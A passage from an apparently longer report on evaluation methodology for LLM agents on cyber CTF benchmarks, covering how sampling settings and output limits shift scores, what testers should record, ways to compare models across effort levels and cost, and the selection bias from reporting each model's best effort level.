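Settings other than effort can also change a CTF score. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) varied three of these on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges they chose from NYU CTF Bench to cover a range of difficulty. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 in D-CIPHER, the planner-and-executor scaffold from the reverse-engineering sweep, with one scored attempt per challenge.

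Two of the settings, temperature and top-p, control randomness. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. A low temperature makes it favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Top-p removes the least likely tokens, so at a top-p of 0.9 the model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together account for 90 per cent of the probability. The third setting is the output limit.

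The output limit seems to have mattered most, but the published numbers conflict. According to the main text, both models did best with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The extended version, *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), repeats this but also gives solve rates by type of challenge, which add up to different totals.

| Output limit | Claude Sonnet 4, main text | Claude Sonnet 4, from rates by type | GPT-4.1, main text | GPT-4.1, from rates by type |
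|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | Below 38 | 20 of 50 | Below 20 | 10 of 50 |
| 4,096 tokens | 38 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| 8,192 tokens | Below 38 | 38 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

2,048 tokens wasn't the best limit for Claude Sonnet 4 in either account. If the rates by type are right, the model solved 18 more challenges at 8,192 tokens than at 2,048. Even the least favourable mix of gains and losses that fits those totals gives a p-value of about 0.008 on McNemar's test, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

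The two accounts disagree about whether a limit of 8,192 tokens helps or hurts. Shao and colleagues suggest that longer responses overwhelm the model's attention, but a higher limit only lets the model finish responses that a lower limit would have cut off. The rates by type are therefore more plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, though they could also contain errors.

The evidence on temperature and top-p is weaker. Based on the rates by type, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 28 to 33 challenges across six temperatures and 26 to 34 across eight top-p values. GPT-4.1 solved 17 to 21 across the temperatures and 15 to 21 across the top-p values. With one attempt per challenge, chance could produce much of this variation. The main text reports that Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at 38 with temperature and top-p both at their maximum of 1.0, which the researchers take as a sign that randomness encourages creative reasoning.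 However, the rates by type give only 33 for the same settings.

Claude Sonnet 4 has three different scores with D-CIPHER's default settings (a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and an output limit of 4,096 tokens): 38 challenges solved in the main text, 33 in the temperature and top-p data, and 28 in the output-limit data. Some rows may be mislabeled. If the labels are right, repeating the same test changed the score by up to 20 percentage points. Half of the gap between 28 and 38 comes from the six miscellaneous challenges. The model solved five of them in the higher-scoring result and none in the lower one, so a fault may have affected that group.

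These differences are large enough to change a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges with the default settings, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4 at its best and many more than Claude Sonnet 4 at its worst.

The output limit may also have affected the effort sweep that Benkraouda and colleagues ran in D-CIPHER. If they kept the default of 4,096 tokens, the limit could have cut off long responses at the higher effort levels, which is another possible reason for Claude Opus 4.7's small decline.

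### What a tester needs to record

A report needs the following details before another tester can make a serious attempt to repeat the result.

| What to record | Why a simple label isn't enough |
|---|---|
| Model version, as requested and as served | A general name can point to a newer version later |
| Effort value and thinking mode, as sent | A blank field means different things on different models and dates |
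| Temperature and top-p, if set | They control randomness and may change the score |
| Output limit, and how many responses reached it | A response can end before the model issues a command |
| Run cap, and which tokens it counts | The hypothetical agent from earlier gets 36 turns or 13 at high effort, depending on the count |
| Reasoning tokens used | They help to show whether the setting took effect |
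| Attempts per challenge, and how the tester combined them | One success in five attempts can count as 20 or 100 per cent |
| Scaffold version and full prompt | An update can change the default effort or the instructions |
| Provider and dates of the runs | The same model can behave differently on another service or after an update |

The value in a configuration file may differ from the value in the request, so it's safer to save the request itself. The response can also help confirm the effort level and model version used. When Moon left the effort field blank for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's API returned `medium` as the level it had applied. For the general name `gpt-5.4-mini`, the API returned a version dated 17 March 2026.

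The total number of reasoning tokens for a whole run is more informative than the count from one call. Claude Sonnet 5 used none on a single easy test question, which could mean either that thinking was off or that it was on but the model didn't use it. On the harder maths problems, the model used some in 140 of 150 calls with a blank effort field, so thinking was clearly on.

The output limit can cause technical failures as well as low scores. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, some benchmarks may produce errors if a model returns an empty answer because it hasn't finished reasoning. A tester who counts these errors as failed attempts will underestimate the model, especially at high effort.

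Official guidance has started to cover some of these details. NAAIMES, a network of government bodies that includes the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It tells outside evaluators to report the reasoning effort alongside their results, keep full logs, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of their code and all relevant settings. NAAIMES recommends frameworks such as Inspect, partly because they log results in a standard way. But if the framework's connection to the model drops the effort setting, the log may still show the value the tester intended, even though the model never received it.

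The document formally excludes tests of agents, so it doesn't cover most of the cyber tests in earlier sections. NAAIMES says many of the document's practices apply to agents anyway, and the case for reporting effort settings is at least as strong in agent tests. The document was published in July 2026, after AISI's posts on its cyber tests, so it may influence what AISI reports in future.

For agents, NAAIMES refers readers to sources including draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, says the draft covers both language models and agent systems and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The guidance is voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter in principle because, according to NAAIMES, it requires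 developers' model evaluations to be reproducible. A developer could hardly meet that requirement for a reasoning model without recording the effort level.

### Four ways to compare two models

Even with a complete record, evaluators still have to choose which effort levels to compare. NAAIMES advises them to score every model's output the same way, but says the right settings for generating that output depend on the test's purpose. Evaluators could compare models at their highest levels, at their defaults, at equal cost, or across the whole range.

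In the following invented example, we know each model's true solve rate, so chance plays no part.

| Average cost per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% (`low`) | 40% (`low`) |
| $2 | 45% (`medium`, default) | 48% (`medium`) |
| $4 | No setting at this cost | 55% (`high`, default) |
| $8 | 65% (`high`) | 58% (`max`) |

**Highest level.** With both models at their top settings, model A leads by seven points. This comparison suits a safety test, which measures what a model can do at full strength. Its main weakness is that the highest level doesn't always give the best score, especially under a tight run cap. The top settings of two models may also differ greatly in cost, though in this example they don't.

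At their **default settings**, model B leads model A by ten points. This comparison is closest to what most customers get. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default to `medium` and added notices about how to change it, most users kept the new default. But an attacker can raise the setting in one line, and the result depends on a commercial decision that the company may reverse a month later. In the example, model B's default also costs twice as much as model A's, so its lead partly reflects higher spending.

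**Equal cost or tokens.** Model B leads by three points at $2 per attempt, and model A leads by seven at $8. A comparison at equal cost is useful to someone with a fixed budget, but the tester can change the winner by choosing a different budget. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol showed a similar pattern on ExploitGym.

Testers also can't equalise cost from price lists alone, because a model with cheap tokens may use many more of them. Moon cites a study in which the model with the lower list price ended up costing more in about a third of 336 comparisons. Testers therefore have to measure the cost of complete attempts, including failed ones.

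The result also depends on which costs the tester counts. Sun and colleagues valued a user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. For GPT-5.6 Terra on terminal tasks, waiting made up more than 80 per cent of the total cost at each setting they compared. Starting at the lowest effort and retrying at `xhigh` only after a failure was 4.8 per cent cheaper than always using `xhigh` when they counted only the provider's charges, and 19.5 per cent cheaper when they included waiting. An attacker who leaves an agent running overnight may not care about the wait, but a security team responding to an intrusion would.

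**A full curve** of solve rate against cost gives readers the most information. It shows that model B is the better choice on a small budget and model A on a large one, and readers can apply any of the other three rules to it. The main drawback is expense, since the tester has to run the whole benchmark at every level. If the tester's budget is fixed, more levels mean fewer attempts at each, and the curves may cross by chance. The graph may also not show a single winner, which is inconvenient for a leaderboard but accurate when the better model depends on the budget.

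For cyber tests, the full curve is the best choice if the tester has the budget for it. If not, a safety test should use the highest level with a generous run cap, ideally with one lower level as a check. A buyer's guide could reasonably use the defaults if it states the levels and the date. The tester should always use the same challenges and scoring for both models, and say in advance which rule will decide the ranking.

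### The bias from reporting the best level

Reporting only the best score from several effort levels overstates the model's ability, because that score is usually partly due to luck.

Suppose a benchmark has 40 challenges, and a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each one at all three of its effort levels. The tester runs every challenge once per level. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points. The best of three independent scores lies, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the true rate:

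0.85 × 7.9 ≈ 6.7 points

The tester would therefore report an average of about 57 per cent for a model whose true rate is 50 per cent at every level. A rival model with the same ability, tested once at its default, would average 50 per cent and appear nearly seven points worse.

The bias also grows with the number of effort levels a model has. With five levels instead of three, the average gain rises to about 9.2 points. Taking each model's best score would therefore favor Claude Opus 5.5 (five levels) over Gemini 4 Argon (three levels) by about 2.5 points, even if effort had no effect on either model.

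The real bias is usually smaller, because few challenges are coin tosses. It depends on *d*, the share of challenges whose result changes between two runs at the same setting. With *n* challenges, the average gain from picking the best of three levels is about

0.85 × √(*d*/(2*n*))

| Share of results that change between identical runs | Average gain from picking the best of three levels, 40 challenges |
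|---|---|
| 50% (every challenge is a coin toss) | 6.7 points |
| 15% | 3.7 points |
| 5% | 2.1 points |

Available data suggest that the lower two rows are more realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from `high` to `xhigh` on terminal tasks, 13 of 89 results changed (about 15 per cent), though some of those changes may reflect a real effect of effort. In Moon's experiment, the model solved only three or four of the 30 maths problems in some but not all of five repeats at the same setting. If it had a 50 per cent chance of solving each of these, about 5 to 7 per cent of results would change between two runs. But the model solved more than 90 per cent of the 30 problems, so its results had less room to vary than they would on a hard CTF benchmark.

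Repeated attempts reduce the bias too. With five attempts per challenge at each level, the gain in the coin-toss example falls from 6.7 to 3.0 points. The bias also shrinks when one level is much better than the rest, since the tester would have picked that level anyway.

A confirmation run removes the bias. The tester uses the first set of runs only to choose a level, then runs the benchmark again at that level and reports the new score. Suppose a model scores 45 per cent at `low`, 50 at `medium` and 60 at `high`, then 52.5 in a second run at `high`. The tester should report 52.5 per cent. Luck may have helped `high` score best in the first set of runs, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second run. Averaging the two `high` scores would bring back half of the bias, and reporting the better one would introduce a new selection bias.

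The new run adds at least a third to the cost of the original three if the chosen level is the most expensive one. It also shows only how well that level works on those 40 challenges, which it may suit better than other challenges. To avoid this, NAAIMES recommends choosing settings on one part of the benchmark and reporting results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks for the final test.

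For a benchmark of 40 challenges, that leaves 8 to 12. With one attempt at each and a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error would be 14 to 18 percentage points, far larger than the bias the split is meant to remove. A tester with so few challenges would do better to choose the level on a different benchmark or before the first run. Moon took the second approach, fixing the models, effort settings, number of calls and statistical methods before looking at any results.
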